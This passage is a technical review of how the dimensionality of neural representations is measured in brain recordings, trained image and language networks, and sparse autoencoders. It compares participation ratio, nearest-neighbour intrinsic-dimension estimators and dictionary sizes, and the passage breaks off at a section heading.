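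Principal component analysis often finds a few dominant components in neural recordings, which is puzzling if linear dimension is usually high. One explanation is that the experiments are simple. De and Chaudhuri cite a result by Gao and Ganguli that the participation ratio cannot exceed a measure of task complexity, and this measure is low for common laboratory tasks. If this is why the measured dimension is low, it should rise quickly as experimenters add task parameters. It should also be higher for natural stimuli or at rest, and there is some evidence that it is. Another possibility is that brain areas use different codes, and some, such as motor cortex, keep their activity close to a low-dimensional flat space.

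### Correcting for small recordings

Small recordings also make the global dimension look low. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, recorded groups of neurons in the taste cortex of rats, with about six neurons per group on average. The participation ratio rose in proportion to the number of neurons, and rose faster between tastes than during them. In their simplest model, all neurons have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, which gives

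$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between neurons, the participation ratio approaches 100 as the number of neurons grows, but it is only 5.7 for six neurons. In a recording that small, the ratio mostly reflects how many neurons the electrodes picked up.

Chun and colleagues derive a general approximation for this bias. For a recording of $Q$ neurons and $P$ stimuli,

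$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The approximation assumes that the true dimensionality, the number of neurons and the number of stimuli are all large, and that response strength is similar across neurons and across stimuli. If the true dimensionality is 50, a recording of 100 neurons responding to 200 stimuli gives a measured value of about 29.

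The bias arises because the denominator of the participation ratio is a sum of squared covariances over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is usually larger than its covariance with other neurons. In a small recording these self-pairs make up a larger share of the sum, so the denominator is too large and the ratio too small. Stimuli paired with themselves have the same effect.

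Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over terms in which all the neurons and stimuli are different. To remove noise, they multiply responses from two presentations of the same stimuli, so that independent noise averages out. They tested the estimator on responses to natural images in four datasets: mouse primary visual cortex, two higher visual areas of macaques (V4 and the inferior temporal cortex), and human inferior temporal cortex. As they removed neurons or images, the corrected estimate changed much less than the usual one.

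The correction improves the estimate of global dimension, but not of the number of variables. For neurons with bell-shaped tuning to one variable, the corrected estimate would converge to roughly $0.40/\sigma$, which depends on the tuning width.

The same method can measure local dimension if it uses only points within a small distance of a chosen point. On noisy artificial data, this local version recovered the true dimension, while TwoNN greatly overestimated it. The local version also gave a much lower estimate than TwoNN in recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaques. Since the true dimension of those recordings is unknown, the artificial data are the main reason to prefer the lower estimate.

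### Head direction, position and movement

Head-direction cells provide the clearest example of a local dimension that matches the number of encoded variables. Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit*, analysed recordings from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus of mice and found the ring described earlier. They identified the ring from neural activity alone, then matched positions on it to the animal's heading. The ring persisted during sleep, when heading could not have been driving the neurons. Ila Fiete, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the circuit's thousands of neurons encode only the animal's heading.

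An intrinsic dimension of 1 describes the head-direction circuit under stable conditions, but one variable is not always enough. *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation* examined periods when the internal compass drifted or reset. The analysis added a second variable for the overall level of activity, and the researchers believe the true number of variables is above two.

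In the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, the gap between intrinsic and linear dimension is larger. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings by Low and colleagues from navigating mice, in which much of the variance lay on a manifold with an intrinsic dimension of about 3 and a far higher linear dimension. Two of the three dimensions corresponded to the animal's position. The third shows that intrinsic dimension can reflect variables the experiment was not designed to study.

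*Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics of rodent hippocampal sequential cell assemblies* provides a simpler case, with rats on a linear track. The researchers averaged each place cell's firing at every position, so the population activity depends by construction on one variable, position. Three principal components held 60–70% of its variance, and reaching 95% took eight on average. In De and Chaudhuri's model, eight components correspond to a tuning width of about 5.5% of the track. The comparison is rough because noise in the averages would also increase the number of components needed.

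The number of components also rises with the number of position variables. In *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, more components were needed to explain the same share of variance in hippocampal activity when mice explored an open field than when they ran around a circular track. This fits the theory, although movement in the open field was also less constrained in other ways.

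The case for low dimensionality in motor cortex rests partly on how few muscles it controls. *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* points out that tens of millions of neurons in the primary motor cortex control at most hundreds of muscles, so many neurons must vary together. This makes a low-dimensional manifold plausible but does not show whether it is flat. Results on the paper's artificial recordings, which were built from firing rates in macaque motor cortex, suggest that the usual local estimators would be of limited help. When Fadanni and colleagues applied TwoNN to the linear version of these data, it estimated about 10 dimensions whether the true number was 10, 20 or 40.

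### Visual cortex

The largest disagreement concerns visual cortex. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues reported that responses to natural images in mouse primary visual cortex have a very high linear dimension. A high linear dimension could reflect either many underlying variables or a few variables on a strongly curved manifold, so Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed the recordings with a local estimator.

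Their method compares the distances between all pairs of points with the distances expected for points spread evenly in every direction of a flat $D$-dimensional space. Because it uses distances of all sizes, the required sample size grows only in proportion to $D$. It overestimates the dimension of curved data, so they apply it to small neighbourhoods and discard those that look curved. For a rolled-up sheet, the estimate falls from 2.73 for the whole sheet to 2.04 for small neighbourhoods. They also tested it on an artificial recurrent network trained to respond in the direction of a stimulus. Two variables, response angle and time within the trial, should determine the network's activity. The method estimated 2.35 dimensions, whereas a linear count of significant components gave 7.

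The brain data came from one mouse, with about 10,000 neurons in each recording. The mouse saw 2,800 natural images in two of the recordings, 32 natural images in a third, and striped gratings moving in 32 directions in a fourth. Before measuring dimension, Fadanni and colleagues removed most of the variation that did not repeat across presentations.

| Stimuli | Local estimate (new method) | Local estimate (TwoNN) | Components for 95% of the variance |
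|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 images | 189 and 215 | 30 and 55 | 1,200 |
| 32 images | 20 | 13 | 28 |
| 32 grating directions | 12 | 17 | 27 |

For the 2,800 images, the participation ratio was about 140. Chun and colleagues' approximation would raise this only to about 150, because there are many neurons and many images. Fadanni and colleagues found no sign of curvature and concluded that the responses fill a nearly flat space of about 150 dimensions. They attribute TwoNN's lower estimates to its known bias at high dimensions.

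The results for gratings cast doubt on this conclusion. Only the direction of movement varied, so the responses should lie near a closed curve, which has a local dimension of 1. But the two local estimates were 12 and 17, probably because the 32 directions were too far apart to show the curve's local shape.

The test that Fadanni and colleagues used can also fail to detect curvature when sampling is sparse. For each neighbourhood, they divide the distance from its centre of mass to the nearest data point by the average distance between nearest neighbours, and treat a ratio above 2 as a sign of curvature. Suppose each of the 32 directions activated a separate group of neurons equally strongly. All 32 responses would then be equally far apart, and the ratio would be about 0.7, even though the responses lie along a ring. With the natural images, 95% of the ratios were below about 0.65. Such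 values could come from a flat space or from widely spaced points on a curved one, so the responses to natural images may have fewer underlying variables than the estimates suggest.

Schmutz and colleagues recorded about 19,000 neurons per session in the visual cortex of mice and assumed that each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of a few shared variables. Their model estimated these variables from 500 neurons and used them to predict the activity of 1,000 others. The table compares how many variables this model and a purely linear model needed to explain 95% as much variance as the best of their models.

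| Condition | Shared variables | Linear dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

The number of shared variables in the model is an approximate upper limit on the intrinsic dimension, because activity that depends smoothly on a set of variables cannot have a higher intrinsic dimension than the number of variables. The number can be larger than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a heading has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs two variables, its sine and cosine.

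For gratings, the limit is well below the linear dimension, as De and Chaudhuri's theory would predict. Some of the variables resembled the sine and cosine of the grating's angle. Without a stimulus, the limit and the linear dimension are almost equal, which gives little evidence of curvature. For natural images, the linear dimension is lower than the limit only because the linear model explained less of the variance. Schmutz and colleagues note that a better model or more data might still find a low-dimensional description. Their recordings provided only a few thousand training examples per session.

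The eigenvalues alone could not settle the question. In both mice and macaques, the eigenvalues for natural images fall roughly as a power law, $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$, with an exponent close to 1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* reports the macaque result from 166 neurons. Schmutz and colleagues conjecture that for $q$ shared variables with random weights,

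$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{2s+1}{q-1},$$

where $s$ describes the smoothness of the neurons' nonlinearity, with 0 for a step and 1 for a ReLU. The exponent of 1.04 found in mice would fit 26 variables with a step and 76 with a ReLU. To estimate the number of variables from the eigenvalues, we would first need to know how each neuron transforms its input.

### Tuned populations and superposition

Tuned populations and superposition can both have a low local dimension and a high global one, but they differ in how the number of features compares with those dimensions. The table compares 1,000 neurons tuned to heading, with a tuning width of 0.075, with the earlier example of 1,000 features in a layer of 100 neurons.

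| | Heading | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 100 |
| Variables or features | 1 | 1,000 |
| Local dimension | 1 | 5 |
| Global dimension | 6 | 100 |

A large gap between the two measures therefore does not tell us whether the number of features equals the local dimension or exceeds both.

Intrinsic dimension estimates $n$ only when the features are underlying variables that can all vary independently at once, as heading and position roughly can. If the features are instead the encoded directions, the heading population has at least six, one for each wave needed to describe its activity.

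Neuroscientists who study sparse coding use the word "feature" differently. In the models that Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) review in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, a feature is a pattern with its own model neuron, such as an edge at a certain angle. There can be more patterns than dimensions in the input, and the review links this to the expansion from about 1 million optic nerve fibres to more than 100 million neurons in the primary visual cortex. This resembles superposition, but the features outnumber the dimensions of the input rather than the neurons that represent them. Intrinsic dimension does not estimate the number of these patterns, because changing one variable, such as an edge's angle, can activate many of them in turn.

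Researchers who emphasise low intrinsic dimension conclude that a population encodes few variables, even when many neurons take part. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what a population encodes, while linear dimension reflects how the brain processes that information. Extra linear dimensions can help other neurons read out one variable without interference from the rest, but too many can make generalising to new situations harder.

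Others argue that focusing on the few largest components misses much of the neural code. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* calls for measuring the whole range of dimensions, and contrasts this approach with the view that the visual system gradually reduces images to a low-dimensional subspace that guides behaviour. Fadanni and colleagues also reject a low-dimensional account of mouse visual cortex.

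These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the same data can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high linear one. The main dispute is over natural images, for which nobody knows the number of underlying variables in advance. De and Chaudhuri suggest testing intrinsic-dimension estimators on simulated noisy neurons with bell-shaped tuning to a known number of variables. This could show how many images an experiment would need for a reliable local estimate.

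## Local and global dimension measured in trained networks

Nobody knows the true number of features in a trained network, but researchers can record all of its neurons, without noise and on as many inputs as they like. This removes two of the main problems with brain recordings, but the measured dimension still depends on what the estimators respond to and which inputs the researcher chooses to compare.

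### Image networks

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to several image classifiers. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell towards the output, and most later studies have found the same pattern. The networks with lower estimates in the last hidden layer also generalised better, according to *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026).

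In the same year, Recanatesi and colleagues trained one network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first network's layers narrowed in steps from 25,088 neurons to 10, and the second's from 16,384 to 10.

Recanatesi and colleagues estimated "local" dimension from the distances between nearest neighbours. For "global" dimension, they linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measured distances along these links, and looked for the sphere whose distances were distributed most like those in the data. Both are intrinsic dimensions, so neither is a global dimension in the linear sense. Recanatesi and colleagues mention that linear methods gave far higher values, but do not report them.

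Both measures were around ten in layers with thousands of neurons. They hardly changed when every layer was doubled in size or when the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

The second network represented 90 more manifolds with 100 classes than with 10, one for each added class. Adding manifolds does not by itself raise the measured dimension, because Recanatesi and colleagues measured each class separately and averaged the results.

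Recanatesi and colleagues interpret the rise in dimension as the network generating features and the fall as it selecting those required for the task. They attribute the fall to training on small random batches, which acts like noise in the weights. In a simplified network, this noise adds a penalty proportional to the total squared activation, so activity that does not affect the next layer shrinks toward zero. On this account, a low dimension near the output reflects the task's requirements, not the layer's capacity.

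The rise in the estimates may not reflect a real increase in dimension. Schulte and Rügamer proved that a ReLU cannot increase the true local dimension, yet ReLU steps increased the estimates by a factor of 1.16 on average. Any increase at short range must therefore come from the estimator. The proof does not cover dimension at longer range, which can change when a network bends or stretches the data. Mixing classes does not explain the rise, because the estimates still went up when Schulte and Rügamer measured single ImageNet classes in ResNet-34.

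### Estimates in language models

Estimates for language models are similarly low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied TwoNN to six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, and the estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 in each. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found values mostly between 5 and 38 in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates orders of magnitude below widths of more than 3,500, with a peak in the middle layers.

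The near-constant peak in the six models may be an artifact of the estimator. On the artificial motor-cortex recordings, TwoNN gave nearly the same value for very different true dimensions, so similar estimates do not show that the models have similar dimensions.

Some results also suggest that these estimates don't count features. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found that better-performing Llama models had lower estimates in the last layer. A better model could have fewer features there, but it seems more likely that the estimate measures something else.

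These studies also differ in which points they compare. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) looks for neighbours within a single "latent thought", a set of activation vectors from one step of a model that reasons in activations instead of words. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pools the tokens that a model generates while solving maths problems. Most others use only the last token of each text, since its activation can depend on all the tokens before it. GRIDE, in the table below, works like TwoNN but can also compare more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th.

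| Work | Estimator | Where the neighbours come from |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Thinking Optimization* | TwoNN | One latent thought |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | Levina–Bickel, 20 neighbours | Up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 problems |
| Baroni and colleagues | TwoNN | Last tokens of 10,000 passages |
| Schulte and Rügamer | TwoNN and GRIDE | Last tokens of 10,000 prompts |
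| Osman and colleagues | GRIDE, 16 to 512 neighbours | Last tokens of 10,000 passages, with a controlled number of different words |

Neighbours from one context share the features that context activates, so those features vary little and add little to the estimate. Pooling tokens across problems does not necessarily avoid this, because with 30 tokens per problem, all 20 neighbours of a token can come from the same solution. The estimate then describes the path of that one solution.

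### What the estimates follow

The exact local dimension of a language model's activations is zero. Schulte and Rügamer derive this from the fact that a model reads tokens from a finite vocabulary. The possible prompts are therefore infinite but countable, and each has a positive probability. The share of the data within a distance $r$ of a prompt's activation never falls below that prompt's probability. As $r$ shrinks to zero, the numerator in the definition of pointwise dimension stays bounded while the denominator grows without limit in magnitude, so the ratio goes to zero.

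The theorem that local dimension equals $k$ assumes that feature values vary continuously, so it does not apply here. An estimate from a language model can only describe how the sampled points are spaced at the scale of the distances between them. The estimate could be close to $k$, even though the exact dimension is zero, if the points filled each flat piece densely enough, but with realistic numbers of features two inputs almost never lie on the same piece.

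In the first layer of a language model, the estimates can be far from the exact dimension. Before any processing, the activations are little more than a fixed list of vectors, one for each token. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that the Levina–Bickel estimate was inflated in this layer.

To find out what the estimators respond to, Schulte and Rügamer examined neighbour distances in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. For example, if the two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, TwoNN's estimate from that one ratio is $1/\ln 1.2 \approx 5.5$. If both distances grow by 1, the ratio falls to 1.1 and the estimate rises to 10.5.

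The activation vectors also became longer from layer to layer. This alone would not change the estimate, because multiplying all distances by the same factor does not change their ratios.

A global linear measure best matched the intrinsic-dimension estimates. Schulte and Rügamer divided each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. The entropy rose and fell much as the estimates did across the layers of all three language models and of various image networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how widely the variance is spread over linear directions.

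This suggestion is plausible but not established, because two curves that each rise once and fall once will look alike whatever causes them. If it is right, a supposedly local estimate tracks changes in global dimension, and its rise in early layers is not evidence that more features are active on each input.

Both kinds of estimate can also depend on the network's internal coordinates. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) examines whether a measured dimension stays the same when we change those coordinates without changing what the network computes. Suppose that two features have perpendicular directions and each has variance 1, so that the participation ratio is 2. We can triple the activations along the first direction and divide the next layer's weights for that direction by three. If only linear maps read the activations, the network's outputs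 and features are unchanged, but the variances are now 9 and 1, and the participation ratio falls to 1.22.

Stretching one direction also changes the distances between neighbours, and therefore the estimates of intrinsic dimension, but not the rank or the exact local dimension. The paper also cites evidence that intrinsic dimension varies with how a text's meaning is composed, while linear dimension varies with more superficial properties.

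### How the choice of words changes the estimate

Osman and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much the estimate depends on the inputs. They first compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a language model of width 4,096, using more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 different prepositions. Nouns had a much higher estimated dimension in almost every layer, which would fit the idea that nouns have a richer variety of meanings. When they instead used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

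To explain the reversal, they built eleven datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia passages that ended in a noun. The first dataset used one noun, the last used 10,000 different nouns, and the others used numbers in between. The text before the noun always varied.

Activations for the same word tend to cluster together. If a dataset has $N$ passages and $w$ different words, each word has $N/w$ passages. An estimator that looks at the nearest $K$ neighbours can stay within one word's cluster as long as $K$ is smaller than $N/w$. It starts to reach other words when

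$$w = \frac{N}{K}.$$

With 10,000 passages and 128 neighbours, that happens at about 78 words. The first comparison had roughly 230 passages per preposition but fewer than four per noun. For prepositions, the estimator mostly measured how one word varies with its context, while for nouns it measured how different words are arranged.

The formula has no adjustable constants, and it correctly predicted the change for six neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512 and for every model tested, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The Levina–Bickel estimator gave the same result. In early and middle layers, nearly all neighbours within the predicted range did end in the same word. In the last layers, the share fell to 20–40% for the datasets with the most nouns, but the estimate still changed where the formula predicted.

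Osman and colleagues call the two cases the local and global regimes, but the estimator measures intrinsic dimension in both. In the local regime, datasets with fewer nouns gave higher estimates, probably because more passages per noun show more of the ways context changes a noun's representation. In the global regime, more nouns gave higher estimates, up to a point. When the estimator used 512 neighbours, the estimates for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost identical.

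The network was the same for all eleven datasets, so its total number of features, $n$, was too. There is also no obvious reason for the number of active features per passage, $k$, to depend on how many other nouns are in the dataset. Yet the estimate changed substantially, so it can't be a measurement of either number.

The plateau at high diversity is more encouraging, and Osman and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the estimate for nouns has stabilised. A stable estimate is useful for comparing layers or types of word if the datasets are equally diverse. It still does not measure the number of features, because at high diversity the neighbours are mostly different words with different active features.

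Some details of the published profiles may also come from the sample. The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so it is probably real. But datasets near the boundary between the regimes had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to a point's neighbours changing from occurrences of the same word to occurrences of other words. Baroni and colleagues also saw a second peak in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models. It might have the same cause, but their passages ended in words of every kind, so the explanation would need testing there.

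### Dimension and position in a text

The studies above mostly compare layers, but Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, compared positions in a text. They took the activations at one position, say the hundredth token, from many different texts and estimated their dimension, then repeated this for other positions. In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose steadily with position.

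As a control, they shuffled the positions within each text and measured again. The result was nearly flat, as we should expect, because shuffling gives every position the same mixture of early and late tokens. The control shows that the rise depends on position, but not which property of later positions causes it.

Lubana and colleagues describe the estimate as an approximation of the number of concepts needed to explain the data. They conclude that this number grows as a text goes on, and that SAEs are wrong to assume that it stays constant. Whether this follows depends on the estimator. For $M$ texts, they scale each activation $x_i$ to length 1 and compute

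$$\hat{D} = \frac{M(M-1)}{\sum_{i \ne j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2}.$$

This is the inverse of the average squared cosine similarity between two texts. Lubana and colleagues show that it estimates $1/\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over all texts. Since the activations have length 1, the eigenvalues of $C$ add up to 1, so the expression is a participation ratio. It differs from the usual one only in that they rescale the activations and do not subtract the mean.

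The estimator measures global linear dimension, although the paper calls it intrinsic dimension. It uses all pairs of texts, not just neighbours, and would give a high value for a single variable that traces a strongly curved line.

The estimate does not measure $k$, the number of features needed to explain one activation. Suppose that a layer has 100 equally common features with perpendicular directions, and that their values are positive as often as negative. The estimate is 100 whether one feature or ten are active in each text.

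The estimator also does not measure $n$. Lubana and colleagues argue that $\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$ is approximately $\sum_i e_i^2$, where $e_i$ is the average squared value of feature $i$. The inverse of that sum would be a soft count of the features in use at this position, across all texts. But the approximation requires the overlaps between feature directions to be negligible in total, which they are not under superposition. For example, with 100,000 equally used features in random directions and 2,304 neurons (the width of Gemma-2-2B), the soft count would be 100,000, but the estimator would return about 2,250.

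Keeping the mean in the data lowers the maximum possible estimate. The average squared similarity is at least the square of the average similarity, so if the cosine similarity between texts averages 0.2, the estimate cannot exceed $1/0.2^2 = 25$. Schulte and Rügamer found an average of around 0.2 between the last-token activations of different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Lubana and colleagues used other texts and positions, but if their activations were about as similar, their estimate would have been 25 or less however many features the model had.

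The estimate could also rise without any new features. For example, if half of each activation's squared length comes from a component that all texts share, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions, the estimate is about 4. If the shared component shrinks to a fifth of the squared length, the estimate rises to about 22.

The measured rise has several possible explanations. More features may be active at later positions, as Lubana and colleagues believe. The activations may have less in common, or the texts may differ more from one another. After one token there are only as many possible contexts as there are tokens in the vocabulary, whereas after a hundred tokens almost every context is unique. The last two explanations involve differences between texts and do not require any single activation to contain more features.

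The rise does support a claim about the global measure, that later activations spread more evenly over the layer's directions. But the next step in Lubana and colleagues' argument depends on the local dimension, the dimension of the tangent space, which their estimator does not measure. They prove that an SAE with too few active latents relative to this dimension must use different latents for neighbouring points.

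They also compared activations within a single text by projecting each one onto the space spanned by those before it. The activations of 500 preceding tokens accounted for up to 80% of its variance. If the variance were spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, 500 unrelated directions would account for about 22%, so later tokens seem to reuse many of the directions from earlier in the text. This fits the earlier point that neighbours from one context share features, and that a sample from one text shows only some of the directions the model uses overall.

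### Models built from local regions

Instead of estimating a dimension, some researchers have divided activation space into regions and fitted a small flat subspace in each. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this with a mixture of factor analyzers, which describes an activation in region $j$ as

$$h = \mu_j + W_j z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_j$ are the main directions in which activations vary around it, $z$ gives the position along those directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise in each neuron. They trained twelve such models on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations for each.

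Shafran and colleagues gave every region ten directions as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping the training manageable, so ten is not a measured local dimension. They also chose the number of regions, and therefore the total number of vectors in the model. Each region has eleven vectors, counting the centre, and the largest models have about 352,000 in total.

The regions did not correspond one to one with features. Some covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Each region became narrower as the number of regions increased. A theme such as emotions was spread over several regions. Related regions lay close together. Among 670 regions, 61% had at least one region with the same theme among their three nearest neighbours.

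Each region also cannot correspond to just one set of active features. Even a model with 1,000 features and ten active at a time has more than $10^{23}$ possible sets, so each of the 32,000 regions must combine a great many sets. The ten directions therefore describe the largest differences within that mixture, not the span of ten active features.

Shafran and colleagues' results show that local structure is useful. They broke down 50 activations with the mixture model and with SAEs, then judged whether the parts made sense in context. Weighted by size, 96% of the mixture model's parts did, compared with 29% for SAEs. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the mixture model has only two parts per activation, a centre and an offset, whereas an SAE has many latents, each of which had to match a description written in advance.

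In a more informative test of where the information lies, Shafran and colleagues changed Gemma-2-2B's activations for a place so that the model would, for example, treat it as being on another continent. Changes that used only the centres of the regions scored 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country, almost exactly the same as changes that used both the centres and the local directions. But on a task that required changing the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, removing the local directions lowered the score from 80% to 39%.

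So the model stores some information mainly in which region an activation belongs to, and some in its position within that region. Region membership is a label and adds nothing to local dimension, so even a perfect measurement of local dimension would miss the information about continents, languages and countries.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared local and global subspaces in layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768. They sorted 120,000 activations from web text into 256 clusters and found the 16 leading principal components of each cluster. Reconstructions of 30,000 new activations from these local subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the 256 leading components of the whole dataset.

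This does not show that the local dimension is 16, because each activation could use up to 16 of the local subspaces, each with 16 directions, for a total of up to 256. Both methods therefore used up to 256 directions per activation, but the global method used the same 256 every time, while the local method could choose from 4,096.

Choosing blocks separately for each point improves a reconstruction even when the data have no local structure. For example, random noise with equal variance in 768 dimensions can be divided into 48 perpendicular blocks of 16 dimensions. Any fixed set of 16 blocks captures 33% of the variance, while the best 16 blocks for each point capture about 47%. This effect may explain some of the advantage in GPT-2. Repeating the test on random data with the same covariance matrix as the activations could show how much.

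Restricting the inputs to a single topic reduced the global dimension far more. Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 components to capture 90% of the variance on prompts about times and dates, and 33 on prompts about geography. Such prompts presumably activate only a small fraction of the model's features, so these numbers depend on the prompts as much as on the layer.

In the global result, 256 components left a quarter of the variance unexplained on general text. The activations in this layer therefore span more than 256 dimensions, so the layer must encode more than 256 directions. This is a modest but valid lower bound on the number of features. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found a peak intrinsic dimension of about 22 in the same model, but this estimate gives no comparable bound because it is based on nearest neighbours, which need not share the same active features.

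## Evidence from sparse autoencoders on language models

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search directly for feature directions, but they choose each SAE's dictionary width and largely determine its L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three Qwen3 language models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares some of these with the SAEs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used in their search for the best L0, and with an older SAE from Gemma Scope, a large collection from 2024.

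| Language model | Year of SAEs | Width | L0 | Dictionary width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2026 | 2,048 | 80 or 160 | About 16,000 or 65,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2026 | 4,096 | 64, 128 or 256 | 32,768 or 65,536 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 2026 | 2,304 | Varied, best near 200 | 32,768 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 2024 | 2,304 | 121 | About 262,000 |

The two Qwen3 dictionaries describe the same activations, so if one of them matches the number of features, the other is wrong by a factor of four.

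The total number of latents for a whole model also depends on how many SAEs are trained on it. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and He and colleagues trained SAEs at three points in each. With 65,000 latents each, those 84 SAEs have about 5.5 million in total, but a feature that persists through many layers may be counted many times.

### How training determines L0

Each common type of SAE has its own way of keeping activity sparse, as a comparison by Lubana and colleagues shows.

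| Type of SAE | What the trainer sets | Effect on L0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Weight of a penalty on the sum of the latents' values | A larger weight lowers it |
| JumpReLU | Weight of a penalty on the number of active latents | A larger weight lowers it |
| TopK | A budget $K$ | Exactly $K$ on every token |
| BatchTopK | A budget $K$ | $K$ on average across a batch |

The Qwen3 SAEs use JumpReLU, but He and colleagues set a target for the penalty, so they chose the values of 80 and 160 in the table.

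Reconstruction quality is not clearly best at any one L0, which makes the choice of L0 matter more. In Bhalla and colleagues' TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, the share of variance explained was 85.2% at an L0 of 64, 86.1% at 128 and 86.2% at 256. A study by He and colleagues also found that L0 had little effect on this measure. When they replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, a higher L0 kept the model's predictions closer to the original, but this favours higher values in general rather than a specific one.

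Reconstruction quality does not determine the dictionary width either. At an L0 of 128, doubling the dictionary width lowered the variance explained by TopK SAEs from 86.1% to 84.8% but raised it for JumpReLU SAEs from 84.6% to 85.2%.

### New, split and unused latents

In the simplest case, a larger dictionary finds more features. Michaud and colleagues consider features that are either present or absent. When a feature occurs, it adds an error of 1 to the loss if the SAE has no latent for it, and only a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if the SAE has one. Adding a latent for feature $i$, which occurs with probability $p_i$, therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. An SAE with $N$ latents minimizes its loss by giving one to each of the $N$ most common features, so the dictionary width is a lower bound on the number of features until every feature has a latent.

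A larger dictionary can also split a feature, replacing one general latent with several narrower ones. He and colleagues suspect that this happened in their SAEs for attention outputs, where the larger dictionary preserved the model's predictions less consistently from layer to layer than the smaller one at the same L0. They suggest that the larger dictionary broke stable features into finer, less consistent pieces, and that specific latents took over part of the activity of general ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not count the split features.

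Other latents never activate in the sampled data. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues examined the few latents whose directions nearly matched another latent's. In each case, the other latent did not activate once across more than 250 million tokens. In the Pythia layer that Bereska and colleagues studied, about a third of the 32,768 latents were inactive throughout the sample.

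Some SAEs may contain duplicate latents. In an SAE with 7,680 latents for an image network, Michaud and colleagues found that a meaningful share had a neighbour with almost the same direction. The SAE was trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which hardly discourages duplicates, because two identical latents at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength.

The dictionary width is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of features. An SAE with 65,536 latents could be trained on a layer with 10,000 features, many of them split or duplicated across latents, or on a layer with a million features, of which the SAE learned only the most common. The number of active latents would be a lower bound if we knew that each one matched a different feature, and an upper bound if we knew that every feature had its own latent.

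Good evaluation scores do not establish either condition. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The latents also depend on the type of SAE. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types trained on the same layer and found that their directions matched only weakly. The SAEs were much more consistent in how activity varied along a particular concept, such as colour, so they seem to capture the same shapes with different sets of latents.

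### Curved features that absorb latents

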